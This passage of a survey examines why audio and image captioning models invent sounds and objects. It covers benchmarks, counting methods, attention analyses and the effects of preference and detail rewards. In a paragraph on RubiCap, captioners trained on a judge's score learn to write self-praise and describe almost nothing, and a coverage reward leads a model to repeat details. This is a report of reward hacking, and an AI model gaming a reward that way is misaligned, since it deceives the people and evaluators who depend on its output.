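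| Audio Flamingo 3 | 1.9% | 15.6% | 87.1% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.9% | 22.0% | 59.7% | 71.1% |
| GPT 4 Audio | 24.4% | 64.3% | 84.4% | 90.7% |

Audio Flamingo 3 almost never answered yes when asked whether an unrelated sound was present, but it accepted the same kind of sound in 87% of cases when the question assumed the sound was there. In one example, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered that a recording of ocean waves contained no seagulls, but it described them when asked how far away they seemed.

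A person who asks how far away the seagulls are implies that they can be heard, and a model may accept this even if the recording has none. That is still a serious fault in a system meant to interpret audio. But a request to describe a recording contains no such hint, so these percentages do not show how often the models invent sounds in captions.

Seth and colleagues also put the false hint into the audio by adding a synthetic voice to the start of the clip, saying something like "Wait, I definitely heard a dog barking in the distance." When asked to describe everything in the combined recording, Gemini 3 Pro accepted the absent sound in 26% of cases if it was unrelated to the scene and 39% if it was plausible. In one clip, a speaker wondered about a car horn before a blues performance. Gemini described a piercing "horn" sound over the band and, when asked, gave the exact seconds at which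 it could be heard.

The best-known figures from AHA-Eval are attack success rates of 95.35% against Audio Flamingo 3 and 79.65% against Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini's figure comes from the condition that misled it most, in which a voice mentioned a plausible sound and the question was then worded as if that sound were present. Audio Flamingo 3's detailed results show 99.19% in that condition, and none of them equals 95.35%. Neither of the best-known figures is an average over all the attacks.

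The newer *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,000 misleading questions about 3,000 clips, such as how many times a cat meows in a recording of a doorbell. Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August 2026, gave an unsupported answer to 36.5% of them. Half of the questions concern outside facts, such as who recorded the clip, so this is not a rate of invented sounds. On questions about the content of environmental recordings, Gemini's rate was 62.6%, compared with 50.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni, a model from 2025. On questions about the content of speech, Gemini's rate was 9.5%.

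Even the 62.6% figure includes questions that misstate a detail of a real sound or deny that a real sound is there. Still, it shows that a recent model often fails to correct false premises about sounds, although it can usually correct them about words.

### Checking free descriptions

Kuan and colleagues adapted both CHAIR measures to audio under the name ECHO, and also measured coverage. The results depend heavily on how a program matches words. Comparing nouns extracted from SALMONN-13B's captions with the reference data flagged 69% of the captions as containing an absent object, while GPT-4 flagged 40%. A noun-matching program can count a harmless difference in wording as an invention, while GPT-4 can recognise two names for the same thing but may also miss a real error.

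Better reference captions reduce another source of error. Huang and colleagues built Clotho-1K in 2026 from the Clotho recordings. They discarded clips whose five human captions differed greatly, then listened to the others repeatedly. They removed anything people had inferred rather than heard and added faint but recognisable sounds the captions had missed. The final set has 1,000 clips, each with one corrected reference. A language model then compared each description with its reference and classified the errors.

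Across thirteen models, the share of descriptions with at least one unsupported detail ranged from 19.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 40.5% for SALMONN-7B. In nearly every model, the most common error was naming the wrong source or material for a real sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 14.5% of its descriptions and added a fabricated event in 6.6%. For SALMONN-7B, the figures were 30.7% and 21.9%.

These rates may be too low for ordinary recordings. Huang and colleagues discarded clips on which people disagreed, which probably removed many with sounds like the faint noise behind the rain, the kind models are prone to guess at. The classification is also less certain than the totals because the judge compared only texts. It can't determine from the word "dog" alone whether the model mistook a noise for a dog or added one out of habit.

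Comparing the same two models across tests shows that a single invention rate means little. Sun and colleagues' figures for free descriptions come from two sets of recordings: AudioSet Strong, which has a large vocabulary of sounds, and DCASE2019, which has mixtures of household sounds in ten classes.

| Test | Source | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question, random absent sound, wrong answers | *HalluAudio* | 16.3% | 1.8% |
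| Yes-or-no question, unrelated absent sound accepted | Seth and colleagues | 1.9% | 23.6% |
| Presupposing question, plausible absent sound accepted | Seth and colleagues | 89.0% | 79.2% |
| Descriptions with an unsupported detail, Clotho-1K | Huang and colleagues | 23.7% | 26.5% |
| Descriptions with an absent sound, AudioSet Strong | Sun and colleagues | 34.0% | 46.0% |
| Descriptions with an absent sound, DCASE2019 | Sun and colleagues | 3.4% | 9.0% |

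A different model does better on each of the two yes-or-no tests. Audio Flamingo 3's tenfold difference between the last two datasets does not mean it is ten times as reliable in a kitchen, because Sun and colleagues ignored any sound they could not assign to one of the dataset's classes. With only ten classes, many invented sounds may have gone uncounted.

### Sounds that usually occur together

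If the language prior causes inventions, models should report an absent sound as present more often when it is plausible for the recording, and they usually do. In AHA-Eval, GPT 4 Audio's rate of false yes answers was 24% for unrelated sounds and 64% for plausible ones. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 11% to 22%. Qwen3-Omni was an exception, with almost the same rate for both.

Labelling errors could produce a similar pattern. A recording of a farm is more likely to contain a faint moo that nobody mentioned than a faint beep, so some of the plausible sounds labelled absent may be present. But about 40% of them would have to be present to explain the whole difference for GPT 4 Audio. That is unlikely because Seth and colleagues kept only clips whose captions agreed, but captions that agree about the main sounds can all omit a faint one.

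The way a program picks words also affects how often it invents sounds. On AudioSet Strong, Qwen2.5-Omni included an absent sound in 46% of its descriptions when it always chose the most probable word, and in 63% when it drew words at random from the more probable ones. This difference is larger than most of the effects of CIDEr training on image captioners, even though neither setting involves a new preference for fluent text.

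### Visible objects that make no sound

Models that receive video can also invent sounds by guessing from the picture. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (2026) gives the example of a skateboarder crashing onto concrete. A model may describe a heavy thud even if the soundtrack has none.

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *AVHBench*, asked models 2,290 questions such as "Is the dog making sound in the audio?" The object was always visible but made a sound in only half of the cases. Video-LLaMA answered yes every time. When Kim and colleagues gave the models only the soundtrack, accuracy rose for all six, for example from 44.3% to 59.6% for OneLLM and from 61.3% to 64.1% for PandaGPT.

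The picture made these models worse at judging sound, but even without it, none did much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Neither Video-LLaMA nor PandaGPT had been trained on audio. The results are therefore better evidence about an early design than about current models.

Seth, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding*, asked 1,000 questions about 300 videos from wearable cameras. Some questions were about real sounds and others were about plausible sounds that were absent, such as hissing in a kitchen where nobody was frying anything. On questions about sounds from the wearer's actions, Qwen2.5-Omni was correct 56.2% of the time when the sound was real, but only 27.3% when it was absent. For background sounds, the figures were 63.4% and 39.5%.

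When asked where the music was coming from in a video without music, VideoLLaMA2 answered that it came from the person's handbag. For another video, it described the sound of digging, apparently because digging tools were visible. It described digging whether or not it received the soundtrack, and with the soundtrack it also described a barking dog.

The researchers' method of making the questions has a weakness. They used Qwen2.5-Omni's own captions to list the sounds in each video, then had a second language model use those lists to propose absent sounds. If Qwen2.5-Omni missed a quiet hiss, the second model could propose a hiss as an absent sound, and the answer key would be wrong. The researchers reviewed the questions by hand, but mainly to remove repetitive or badly worded ones.

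Accuracy on such tests can also improve without a model inventing fewer sounds. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) describes newer models that did better on the AVHBench questions after further training, mostly because they detected real sounds they had previously missed. Their accuracy on silent objects fell by less than four percentage points.

### Training that never mentions absence

Captions describe what is in a recording and rarely what is missing, so a person would write "rain falls as a car passes" without adding "there is no dog". Imitation training on such captions makes "dog" less likely as the next word wherever the reference has a different word, but it never requires the model to state that a dog is absent or to explain that a question about one is mistaken.

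An experiment by Kim and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this matters. They trained the part of Video-LLaMA that connects the audio encoder to the language model, using ordinary audio captions, and accuracy on questions about whether a visible object was making a sound rose from 50.2% to 58.1%. When they instead trained the language model on 87,624 questions and answers about what was audible or visible in other videos, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 76.6%. Doing both raised it to 77.3%.

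Training on the questions helped much more than training on the captions, but the questions had the same format as the test and changed a different part of the model. Some of the gain may come from practice at answering yes or no. The experiment does not show that a model trained on absent sounds would write more accurate captions.

### Human captions with inferred sounds

The people who write reference captions can also introduce invented sounds. Clotho's annotators worked from the audio alone, but Huang and colleagues still had to remove sounds that they had inferred from experience. AudioCaps annotators could also see the video, so they might report a bark from a dog they saw but didn't hear. An audio captioner can learn to imitate such a caption only by inferring the bark from other sounds, such as footsteps or traffic.

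Using such a caption as a reference also makes invention rates look too low. If it mentions a dog that is silent in the recording, a model that invents a bark gets credit for it, and a model that leaves the dog out scores lower on coverage. References that omit real sounds have the opposite effect and make invention rates look too high. Huang and colleagues do not report how many phrases they removed, so it is unclear how common inferred sounds are in Clotho.

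They suggest a related cause. Some recordings allow several reasonable interpretations, but a training caption usually presents one as certain. A model trained on thousands of such captions learns to name a definite source for an ambiguous noise. This could produce confident inventions even without any preference for fluent text.

### What the model attends to when it invents a sound

In a language model, a mechanism called attention determines how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. One theory is that a model invents sounds because it gives the audio too little attention. Seth and colleagues found some support for this in Qwen2.5-Omni, which gave the audio less attention for questions that presupposed an absent sound than for direct questions about one.

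Sun and colleagues asked Audio Flamingo 3 for free descriptions of 495 AudioCaps clips and recorded its attention as it wrote. The model's total attention to the audio was about the same whether it was naming a real or an invented sound, but it could focus on different moments in the recording. Too little attention to the audio therefore cannot fully explain the invented sounds.

The researchers then examined what the model's internal vectors represented at those moments. They adapted a method called LatentLens, which searches a large collection of captions for text that produces similar vectors in the same language model. In one recording, Audio Flamingo 3 correctly mentioned flowing water but invented a bleating goat. The captions nearest to the audio linked to "water flows" were about water, while those nearest to the audio linked to "goat baas" gave no evidence of a goat.

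Sun and colleagues checked the method on recordings with known sounds. For Audio Flamingo 3, the nearest caption named a matching sound about 49% of the time, compared with 1% when they replaced the recording with silence. So the vectors contain information about the sound, though the method recovers it imperfectly.

They then used the comparison to build a detector that flags a sound if too few of the retrieved captions support it. On AudioSet Strong, 86% of the sounds it flagged in Audio Flamingo 3's descriptions were absent from the reference labels, and the detector caught 66% of such sounds. It was much less reliable for Step-Audio 2 mini, where only 43% of the flagged sounds were absent from the labels. These figures may overstate the detector's accuracy because, according to their records, the researchers selected the test clips after looking at outcomes.

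The mismatch is evidence about where an invention begins. If the encoder had mistaken a noise for a goat, the vectors should resemble descriptions of goats. When they do not, the error more likely arises later, as the language model chooses its words. Encoder mistakes could still have caused some of the inventions that the detector missed.

#### Silencing the attended audio

To test whether the attended audio contributed to the invention, Sun and colleagues silenced it and had the model describe the clip again. In the goat example, they silenced the ten short stretches that had received the most attention while the model wrote about the goat. The new description was "A crowd of people are talking loudly with each other." It left out the goat, but it also left out the water, which was in the recording.

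They repeated the test on 500 AudioSet Strong clips for each of three models, silencing the stretches of audio behind every sound the detector flagged. For comparison, they also silenced random stretches. The table gives the share of mentioned sounds absent from the labels, followed by coverage.

| Model | Absent sounds, original audio | Absent sounds, attended stretches silenced | Absent sounds, random stretches silenced | Coverage, original audio | Coverage, attended stretches silenced | Coverage, random stretches silenced |
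|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22.7% | 16.8% | 26.7% | 31.8% | 33.5% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 30.5% | 23.4% | 38.7% | 35.5% | 36.7% | 32.1% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 19.7% | 19.4% | 35.2% | 30.5% | 27.8% | 23.6% |

Sun and colleagues stress that silencing can remove real content, as it did with the water. But on average, coverage of real sounds fell only for Step-Audio 2 mini, which also showed almost no reduction in invented sounds. The other two models invented fewer sounds and covered slightly more of the real ones. A refined version of the method, which protects the audio behind well-supported sounds, did a little better for those two models.

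Silencing random stretches of audio increased the number of invented sounds in all three models, but silencing the audio behind a suspected invention reduced the number in two models. Random silencing perhaps left the models with less audio to work from, or the sudden gaps misled them. If the suspected inventions had come only from the language prior, silencing the audio behind them should not have helped.

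A real noise may therefore often prompt the model to name something, and the language prior may then supply the name. This would fit the mismatch inside the model, the frequency of wrong sources in Clotho-1K, and the rain recording, where the faint noise would prompt the model to mention a sound and the setting would suggest a dog. Sun and colleagues did not test this combined explanation directly.

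### Real sounds that count as invented

All of these measurements depend on knowing what a recording contains. Suppose the rain recording also has water dripping from a gutter, but the reference mentions only rain and a car. A model that correctly mentions the dripping would appear to have invented one of its three sounds. For some clips in MISHAP-Bench, the only evidence is the uploader's description, which may not mention every sound.

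Even with a fixed list of labels, a program needs a rule for deciding whether two names match. A caption may say "animal" where the label says "dog". Sun and colleagues scored the same set of Audio Flamingo 3 descriptions under several rules. When the rule allowed either name to be broader than the other, 15% of the mentioned sounds counted as invented. When it allowed a difference in only one direction, the figure was 20% or 36%, depending on the direction.

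Scoring rules can also exaggerate the errors models make when answering questions. Soi and colleagues had people check 1,000 answers from each of AHa-Bench and HalluAudio. The original scoring methods found substantially more hallucination than the people did. These methods had marked some answers as hallucinated even though the model had expressed uncertainty, corrected a misleading question or given an incomplete but accurate answer.

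This problem matters for any test of preference training. Suppose a captioner names three sounds before training, all of them in the reference, and afterwards also names a fourth that is real but missing from the reference. Its measured invention rate rises from zero to 25%, although it is more informative and no less accurate. Training that rewards detail could look harmful for this reason alone, so researchers would need people to listen for the additional sounds.

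### Tests of wording and preference training

These benchmarks show that models invent sounds and provide some evidence about why. They cannot show whether a reward for natural wording makes the problem worse, because none of them varies the fluency of the models' output while keeping its content the same. Most test only finished models, so they also cannot separate the effects of preference training from those of earlier stages.

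Seth and colleagues did compare a model before and after preference training, but they used preferences designed to prevent invented sounds. Their training set, AHA-Guard, contains 120,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Some pairs concern absent sounds. Others concern real sounds, and their rejected answers either omit a real sound or add a false one. These pairs are meant to keep the model from learning to deny every sound.

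They used these pairs to train Qwen2.5-Omni with DPO. When a written question presupposed a plausible but absent sound, the trained model accepted it 40.2% of the time, down from 79.2%. On yes-or-no questions about such sounds, the acceptance rate rose from 28.3% to 33.2%. When a voice in the recording had mentioned a plausible sound and the model only had to describe what it heard, the rate fell from 94.6% to 67.8%, but it stayed at 69% for unrelated sounds. The results do not include accuracy on real sounds, so it is unclear whether the model also began to deny some of those.

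The experiment shows that preference training can reduce some inventions when the preferred answers are the accurate ones. It does not show what happens when people choose the caption they like best, because the training data did not include such choices.

Huang and colleagues came closer to testing confident wording. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni examples of noise with cautious descriptions, then counted how many of its captions contained words from a list of definite terms. With their main set of examples, the share of captions with an unsupported detail fell from 26.5% to 17.0%, while the share with definite terms hardly changed, from 4.3% to 4.0%. With less uniformly worded examples, the share with definite terms rose to 5.2%, but the share with an unsupported detail still fell to 19.1%. Words for specific events became less common in both cases. In this model, at least, the captions became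 more accurate mainly by naming fewer specific events rather than by sounding less certain.

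## Longer descriptions, more detail and more errors

Captions may become less accurate when they name more specific events, just as they can become more accurate by naming fewer. If people prefer detailed captions and models learn to write them, errors may become more common because the captions make more claims, and smooth wording may contribute little. This explanation is simpler than the fluency hypothesis and has more direct evidence, although much of that evidence depends on how researchers count errors.

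### Counting errors per caption or per claim

Suppose a model describes a street recording in four claims, one of them false. After further training, it makes 20 claims about the same recording, three of them false. The number of errors has tripled, but the share of claims that are false has fallen from 25% to 15%, so a reader has better reason to trust any one claim.

Measures that count captions with at least one error are also sensitive to length. If each claim has the same probability $q$ of being false, independently of the others, a caption with $n$ claims contains an error with probability

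$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With $q$ at 5%, the chance of at least one error is 14% for three claims and 64% for 20. The sentence version of CHAIR and the error rates on Clotho-1K both count captions with at least one error. A model that learns to write longer captions will therefore score worse on both measures even if $q$ stays the same, and training that shortens captions will improve the scores.

Added detail can also raise the error rate per claim, because the extra claims tend to be harder. Suppose a model is wrong about 4% of the main sounds in a recording and about 20% of finer points such as materials and distances. A caption with five claims about main sounds has an expected error rate of 4%. Adding 15 claims about finer points raises it to 16%, though the model is no less accurate on either kind. To attribute the increase to wording, researchers have to compare claims of similar difficulty.

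### A fill-in-the-blank test

In October 2025, Ma and colleagues compared the length of Gemini 2.5 Pro's captions with two ratios. The detail ratio is the share of a clip's fine-grained information that the caption describes correctly. The hallucination ratio is the share of the mentioned details that are wrong, such as an animal in the distance that the caption misidentifies. Both ratios rose with length. The hallucination ratio is a rate per mentioned detail, so more claims of equal reliability would not have raised it. It could have risen because longer captions made harder claims or because they described harder clips. Gemini set the length of each caption itself, and a crowded scene may lead to both a long caption and more mistakes.

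The same researchers built a test, Omni-Cloze, that separates leaving a detail out from getting it wrong. Each of its 2,320 short clips comes with a checked description in which 30 details are left blank. The model under test writes its own caption without seeing this description, and a language model then fills in the blanks using only that caption. For each blank, the language model can pick the right answer, one of three plausible wrong answers, or "Not Given". If a caption never mentions the rain, the blank for rain gets "Not Given" and counts as an omission. If the caption calls the rain a waterfall, the blank gets a wrong answer and counts as a hallucination.

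The table gives results for the audio blanks. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the share of wrong answers among the details that a caption stated.

| Model | Left out | Wrong | Correct | Wrong, among details stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN-13B | 87.4% | 2.1% | 10.6% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 71.4% | 2.8% | 25.8% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 60.3% | 4.0% | 35.8% | 10.0% |
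| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.2% | 6.2% | 42.6% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.3% | 4.7% | 48.0% | 9.0% |
| Audio-Captioner | 41.0% | 5.8% | 53.2% | 9.8% |

The models that leave out less generally have more wrong answers, but their stated details are no less reliable. Better models may be both more detailed and more accurate, which would hide any reduction in accuracy caused by added detail. Comparing the rows for Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio-Captioner partly avoids this problem, because Ma and colleagues made the second model by training the first to imitate detailed descriptions. Correct and wrong answers both roughly doubled, and the error rate per stated detail stayed just under 10%. This training did not use human preference, so added detail alone can raise the number of errors, at least when models learn it by imitation.

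The two available tests give conflicting results for Omni-Captioner, the version that also receives video. On Omni-Cloze, 15.6% of its stated details were wrong, compared with 13.1% for Qwen2.5-Omni. On an older test that counts missed and invented events in videos, it missed fewer events than Qwen2.5-Omni (17.8% against 26.3%) and invented fewer (10.9% against 21.7%).

Omni-Cloze checks only details that appear in its own descriptions, which is a serious gap for a study of invented events. In the rain recording, the dog in caption B would count as an error only if one of the blanks concerned the background noise. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot reliably catch wholly invented content.

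The descriptions that Audio-Captioner imitated came from a system in which a language model repeatedly queries other models about a recording and compares their answers. With more rounds of queries, the descriptions gained correct details and the rate of wrong ones fell, levelling off after five or six rounds. More detail therefore brings more errors mainly when a model adds it without gathering more evidence.

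### Completeness and invention in 13 audio models

*AudioCapBench* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI and Google on 1,000 clips of environmental sound, music and speech. GPT-4.1 compared each caption with human reference captions and scored it from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and avoiding invention. A 10 for avoiding invention means the caption contains nothing invented. The table gives the completeness and invention scores for five of the models.

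| Model | Completeness | Avoiding invention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.39 | 5.42 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 5.12 | 6.30 |
| GPT Realtime | 4.46 | 4.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.43 | 6.47 |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | 1.41 | 7.90 |

Of the 13 models, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the most complete captions, while GPT-4o mini Audio wrote the least complete ones and invented the least. Qiu and colleagues describe GPT-4o mini Audio's captions as brief and generic. Its accuracy score was only 1.63, so it scored well for avoiding invention mostly because it said so little about the recordings.

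The trade-off is loose, though. GPT Realtime and Gemini 2.0 Flash covered almost the same amount, but their scores for avoiding invention differ by more than a point and a half. Part of the difference may come from the settings. The researchers had to run the Realtime models with some randomness in word choice, whereas the Gemini models always took the most probable word. Random choice increased invention in Qwen2.5-Omni's descriptions.

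GPT-4.1 judged whether captions contained invented sounds by comparing them with the references, and it never received the audio. This puts detailed captions at a disadvantage. Some of the sounds Gemini 3 Pro was penalized for inventing may have been real ones that no annotator had written down.

### When every model writes well

Qiu and colleagues also considered scoring fluency, but dropped it because every model scored above 9 out of 10. Raters would have to choose between captions this fluent on some other basis, as with the text models that Hosking and colleagues tested in 2023.

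Grammar is therefore unlikely to push models at this level to invent objects or sounds. A preference for "natural-sounding" captions would have to do so through tone or detail. For example, a rater might favour "a dog barks in the distance" because it sounds confident or because it adds something to the scene.

This argument has some limits. The fluency scores came from a language model, and people may notice differences in rhythm or flow that the scores don't capture. The 13 models had finished training, so a reward for fluency could have shaped them earlier, when their sentences were worse. All 13 were also commercial systems, and a small captioner trained on a few thousand clips may still write badly enough for grammar to decide which of its captions a rater prefers.

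### Where errors fall in a long caption

In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether errors simply accumulate as a caption goes on, which would make the end the worst part. They used six image captioners and 198 pictures. They broke a detailed human description of each picture into single claims and had a language model find any sentence in the generated caption that supported or contradicted each claim. They then divided each caption's sentences, in order, into quarters.

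On average across the six models, contradicted sentences made up 37% of the first quarter, 47% of each of the two middle quarters and 39% of the last. These figures give more weight to sentences with several claims or finer details, but the pattern remained without the weighting. Sentences that neither matched nor contradicted any claim rose from 10% of the first quarter to 28% of the last.

Errors therefore peak where, according to Hu and colleagues, the models move on from the main objects to smaller ones, attributes and relations. That fits the idea that the problem is detail rather than length. Many descriptions end with sentences like "the overall atmosphere is calm and pleasant", which are fluent and invent no object. A model can evidently keep producing smooth prose without making a checkable claim.

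The labels come from comparing texts, but volunteers checked samples of them against the pictures. They found that 139 of 150 sentences labelled as contradicted did conflict with the picture. Of about 100 unmatched closing sentences from one of the models, 88% were filler, 8% were correct details missing from the reference and 4% were wrong.

### Whether raters favour length

Detail can explain the effects of preference training only if raters reward it. The largest set of relevant votes comes from Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *VisionArena*, who collected 30,000 conversations in which members of the public put a request about a picture to two anonymous models and chose the better answer. To estimate how much style mattered, the researchers added style to the Bradley-Terry model:

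$$P(\text{answer 1 wins}) = \sigma(\beta_1 - \beta_2 + \gamma z)$$

Here $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the general strengths of the two models, $z$ is the normalised difference in a feature such as length, and $\gamma$ is the influence of that feature on the vote. For length, $\gamma$ was 0.27 over all requests and 0.46 for requests to describe a picture, the highest of any category. If the two models were equally strong, an answer with a one-unit lead in normalised length would have a 61% chance of winning a vote on a picture description, compared with 57% over all requests.

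Every other feature had a much smaller coefficient than length. The number of entities mentioned, a measure of how specific an answer was, had a coefficient of 0.09 for captioning, and those for bold type, lists and headings were between −0.04 and 0.07. Chou and colleagues attribute the high captioning rank of one model, InternVL, largely to style, such as formatting, but their figures suggest that length is the more likely reason.

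These votes are from 2024, and the analysis did not measure accuracy. A longer description usually contains more true information, so voters may have preferred the information rather than the length itself. The entity count accounts for only part of this information, since it would miss details such as colour, position or movement.

Researchers who want accurate votes now try to counteract the effect by instructing raters. For *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) collected 6,522 votes on detailed captions, mostly from graduate students in language technology. They told raters to penalise invented objects strictly and ignore length and style. The exception was when two captions were similar in quality, in which case raters were to mark down the longer one if it was noticeably too long. Raters spent an average of 142 seconds on each comparison, much longer than a casual voter is likely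 to spend.

Even these raters valued specific wording. For a picture of a mural, one caption mentioned "a woman" and another a possible deity or spiritual figure. The first was correct, but the raters preferred the second because it was more informative. Training a model on such votes would encourage specific descriptions whenever they were probably right, and strict penalties for invented details would have to discourage guessing the rest of the time.

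In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) asked paid annotators in the Philippines to compare captions from five sources and warned them to be careful with longer ones, "which may sound detailed but include fabricated content". The annotators still rated the long captions from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and InternVL3 higher than the short ones from Florence-2 and the original web text.

The win over the web text means little, because that text is often unrelated to the picture. The win over Florence-2 is more interesting, because Aubin and colleagues describe its captions as short but accurate. Annotators may have valued the extra detail or missed errors in it. They had about 50 paid hours in total, or 36 seconds per picture if they covered all 5,000. The study did not count invented details in the winning captions, so it cannot show whether the warning worked.

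The October 2026 study gives clearer evidence about length, but its raters were five unpaid volunteers from the researchers' own circle. They ranked three unlabelled captions for each of 100 pictures. The captions came from PAGER, which Hu and colleagues had trained to write long captions with better evidence; CapRL, an earlier model trained with a different reward; and a model trained only by imitation. The lengths in the table are averages on the study's two test sets.

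| Model | First places out of 500 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PAGER | 389 | 412 and 423 |
| CapRL | 91 | 475 and 464 |
| Imitation only | 20 | 131 and 128 |

The shortest captions lost heavily, but the longest did not win. The volunteers praised PAGER's fuller coverage and its transitions, and described CapRL's captions as list-like. Presentation may therefore have influenced their preferences as well as detail, but nobody varied it separately.

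Another comparison suggests that longer captions can win even when they add few facts. In pairwise tests on one of the two sets, PAGER beat the model it started from by 133 to 6, excluding ties. Both models' captions contained about 14 facts on average, estimated by multiplying average length by the reported density of facts, but PAGER's used 60% more tokens. PAGER also contradicted the references less often, which could equally explain the result.

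Ma and colleagues also collected human votes, and models that people ranked higher tended to score higher on Omni-Cloze, with a correlation of 0.91. But the annotators judged only which caption was more detailed. Their votes confirm that people can recognise detail, but don't show how much people like it or whether they checked it.

### Rewards for detail

Rewarding detail can lead to repetition rather than invention. While developing PAGER, Hu and colleagues tried a reward based only on coverage of the claims in the human description. The model learned to repeat or reword the details that earned the most reward. To stop this, they penalized captions that exceeded a length budget, which was larger for pictures with more to describe. Hegde and colleagues also penalized audio captions that exceeded a length budget.

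A different change did affect accuracy. PAGER's reward gives extra credit for supported details in the middle of a caption and penalises vague sentences at the end. When the researchers replaced this with a single scheme that gave more weight to later claims, the share of vague sentences in the last quarter fell slightly, from 33% to 31%, but the share of contradicted ones rose from 24% to 29%. The model had apparently filled some of the space with incorrect details. Since the change concerned where the reward encouraged detail, this is fairly direct evidence that encouraging detail can produce errors without any new reward for wording.

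Whether the full method reduced errors depends on whether they are counted per sentence or per caption. Averaged over the four quarters, the share of contradicted sentences fell from about 37% in the starting model to 32% in PAGER. But the captions grew from 257 to 412 tokens on one test set and from 229 to 423 on the other. If sentences stayed about the same length, each caption contained roughly 40% to 60% more contradicted sentences.

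A confident tone can also replace detail, as Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) found in *RubiCap* when they tested one of the methods they compared with their own. In that method, a model judge gave each image caption a single quality score from 0 to 10, relative to a reference caption. At the two smaller model sizes, training on this score eventually produced captions that contained self-praise, such as "This image description is absolutely correct and complete", and described almost nothing. For one of the training sets, the middle-sized model's captions won only 7.8% of comparisons with captions from the same model without this training.

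This was reward hacking through assertiveness. The captions were fluent and extremely confident but mentioned hardly any objects, real or invented. People would not have been fooled for long, so the result reflects a vague scoring rule and a weak judge more than human taste. Still, it shows that a reward for sounding good can reduce detail, in which case CHAIR might even record fewer invented objects.

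Huang and colleagues had better results with a checklist for each picture, based on what several strong models agreed was there and on what the captioner had missed or got wrong. They then limited captions to a fixed number of words and had another model answer questions from the captions alone. With a limit of 100 words, their largest model improved on its starting point by 12.01%. In a separate blind ranking without the word limit, GPT-5.4 gave the same model the lowest penalty for invention of all the captioners compared. The model also matched one about ten times its size for completeness. A captioner can therefore give raters the extra detail they want without using more words or guessing more.

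## Audio captioners trained on human preference

The commercial models that Qiu and colleagues tested all wrote fluent captions, but many audio captioners are much smaller. In the early 2020s, these smaller models often stopped mid-sentence or repeated themselves, so researchers introduced scores that penalise such faults. The scores gave developers a reason to favour fluent text before anyone trained an audio captioner on listeners' choices.

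### A score that penalises broken sentences

In 2021, *Can Audio Captions Be Evaluated with Image Caption Metrics?* showed that scores that count matching words can favour a wrong caption. The human reference for one recording is "Paper crackling with female speaking lightly in the background". The accurate caption "Young woman speaking with crinkling noise" shares few words with it and gets a CIDEr score of 0.11. "Wind blowing lightly followed by a female speaking" gets 0.41, although it replaces the paper with wind. Adding the meaningless words "and in the" to the end raises the score to 0.64.

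The same researchers proposed a score called FENSE, which compares meanings instead of words. It uses Sentence-BERT, a language model that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. For a caption $c$ with reference captions $r_1, \ldots, r_m$, the similarity is

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\big(v(c), v(r_j)\big)$$

where $v$ is the vector of a sentence. A second network estimates the probability $e(c)$ that the caption contains a language error, and the final score is

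$$\text{FENSE}(c) = \begin{cases} s(c) & \text{if } e(c) \le 0.9 \\ s(c)/10 & \text{if } e(c) > 0.9 \end{cases}$$

The error detector flags captions with unfinished sentences, repeated events, repeated adverbs, missing conjunctions or missing verbs. The researchers trained it on human captions that they had damaged on purpose. In a check on 723 machine captions, 96.8% of the captions it flagged contained an error, and it flagged 76.4% of the captions that had errors.

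The table applies the formula to the rain recording, using made-up similarities.

| Caption | Similarity | Flagged | FENSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rain falls steadily as a car drives past and a" | 0.80 | yes | 0.08 |
| "Rain falls steadily as a car drives past and a dog barks in the distance" | 0.70 | no | 0.70 |
| "Rain is falling. A car passes. There is an unclear noise in the background." | 0.75 | no | 0.75 |

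The unfinished caption makes no false claim, but it scores far below the one with the invented dog. The plain caption keeps its full score because its grammar is correct. FENSE therefore penalises broken sentences without rewarding smooth ones. A captioner can avoid the penalty either by finishing the sentence with the invented dog or by stopping after "past".

FENSE is good at detecting a wrong sound when both captions are grammatical. *CAF-Score* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in 96.4% of pairs, FENSE scored a human caption higher than a copy in which a language model had replaced one noun.

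FENSE may penalize bad grammar more heavily than listeners do. *MACE* (2024), a later score that also uses the recording, fitted the penalty to human choices. The best setting removed 30% of the score, instead of FENSE's 90%, and only when the detector's error probability exceeded 0.97.

### What the FENSE raters preferred

To test the score, the researchers had four raters listen to each recording and choose the better of two captions "in terms of description accuracy and fluency". On AudioCaps recordings, the penalty raised FENSE's agreement with the raters from 73.6% to 84.6% when machines had written both captions. The penalty made little difference when a person had written at least one of them. So the raters did mark down broken sentences, but the researchers had asked them to consider fluency.

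One of the systems that raters judged captioned each recording by finding the most similar one in the training data and reusing its human-written caption. On Clotho, raters preferred these reused captions to those of three trained captioners. This seems to support the fluency hypothesis, since the reused captions were natural English but described a different recording.

However, similar recordings often share their main sounds, and the trained captioners of 2021 also made many factual errors. The raters did reject well-written captions that didn't fit the recording. When they compared a human caption of the right recording with one of a randomly chosen recording, their choices matched FENSE's in 98.4% of cases on AudioCaps and 94.7% on Clotho, so they must have rejected the unrelated caption nearly every time. The borrowed captions fall between the correct and unrelated ones, and nobody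 counted how many absent sounds they mentioned.

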